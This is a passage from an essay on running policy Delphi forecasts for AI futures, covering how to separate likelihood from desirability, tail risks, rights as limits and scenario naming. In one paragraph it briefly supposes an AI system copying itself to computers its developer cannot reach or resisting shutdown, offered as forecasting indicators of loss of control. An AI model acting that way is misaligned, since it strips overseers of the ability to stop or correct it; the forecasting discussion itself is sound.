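For a policy Delphi, Turoff allowed a month or more just to write the first questionnaire, and wanted at least two professionals to run the process so that they could check each other. But four colleagues can do a small version in an afternoon, with definitions on a whiteboard and numbers on slips of paper. They will miss a good deal, but will at least find out whether they disagree about what will happen or about what they want to happen.

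### Where the separation stops

Somebody still has to choose which futures to include, and that choice is a value judgment, like the ones Rudner and Douglas found in science. The best remedy is to let other people add to the list. Respondents in a policy Delphi can propose new options, and Turoff advises inviting a few people who always come up with something unexpected. If forecasters give "none of these" a high probability, such as 30%, the team has probably left out something big.

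Some outcomes are hard to define without evaluating them, and "loss of control" may be the most important of these for alignment. If a president follows an AI system's advice 99% of the time because the advice is nearly always good, whether humans have lost control depends on what sort of control is worth having. The public rated "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than experts did, perhaps partly because the two groups interpreted the phrase differently.

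A team can partly separate likelihood from desirability by asking about narrower events, such as whether the developer could shut the system down within an hour, whether the system has copied itself to computers the developer can't reach, and whether any official has overruled it in the past year. Forecasters can estimate the chance of each, and the people giving scores can decide how much each matters. These questions may miss part of what the original label meant, as Williams would have expected, because a future could pass all three tests and still strike most people as one in which humans are no longer in charge.

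In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) argue that the separation is easier than critics have made it look, because not every trace of evaluation has to be removed. In a technical controversy, they think it is enough to separate blatantly evaluative statements from factual ones. Values can stay if all the contending groups share them or if they are too subtle to affect a practical decision. By this test, forecasters can still call a pandemic a catastrophe. "Loss of control" is harder, because people who want to hand some authority to AI will use the term differently from people who don't, and the difference affects what they would do.

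Averages can hide the outcomes people worry about most. A future that scores 5 for certain has the same expected score as an even gamble between 10 and 0, but few people would be indifferent between them if 0 means extinction. In theory the scores should already allow for this, but most people who fill in a table won't have thought about gambles. The team should therefore also publish the chance of a very bad result. For the group worried about catastrophe, the combined probability of futures that score 3 or less falls from 60% without the campaign to 40% with it, if its supporters are right. That is easier to understand than a rise in the expected score from 4.85 to 6.10.

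Rights are harder to express as weights. Somebody who thinks no amount of growth could justify handing authority to AI won't accept a calculation in which enough growth does. The team can use a limit for this person instead, for example by rejecting any policy that raises the probability of H. The campaign passes on the supporters' forecast that it will lower this probability from 15% to 10%, and fails on the sceptics' forecast that it will raise it to 25%. But nearly every policy slightly changes the probability of nearly everything, so a limit that allows no increase would probably forbid doing anything. The person may object to setting a threshold, but they have to say how large an increase is too large.

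Scores for futures also leave out how the world got there. Two treaties could lead to the same S, one reached by negotiation and the other after missile strikes on data centres. A team should list separately what a policy does to people along the way. It will have to state some objections in words because no score expresses them properly.

Plain labels are harder to remember than insults or compliments. The Mont Fleur names lasted for years in the South African media, and neutral ones probably wouldn't have. But a name can be vivid without implying that one future is better than another. Shell's Mountains and Oceans are examples, and an AI team might call its four futures Levelling Off, Five Firms, Handover and Treaty. "Handover" will sound ominous to some people and sensible to others, but a memorable word can't be much more neutral than that. A campaign that needs a stronger name can use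 one, as long as the name stays out of the technical report.

A hopeful vision can also help bring about the future it describes, and giving it a low probability may discourage the people who would have to do the work. In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff, D. Sam Scheele argues that decision-makers can negotiate a picture of the future and, if enough people come to share it, realise it through successive choices. On this view, a team that records only what people expect gives up one of the more useful things it could do, which is to help build that shared picture.

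The procedure allows a team to write such a vision, as long as it labels the vision as a recommendation and is honest about the odds. Stating low odds may well lose the team some supporters, but a conditional forecast can help. If a treaty has a 10% chance overall but a 40% chance once both governments have agreed to inspections, campaigners can cite the 40% figure as long as they state that condition. Mentioning inspections also gives their supporters something specific to ask for.
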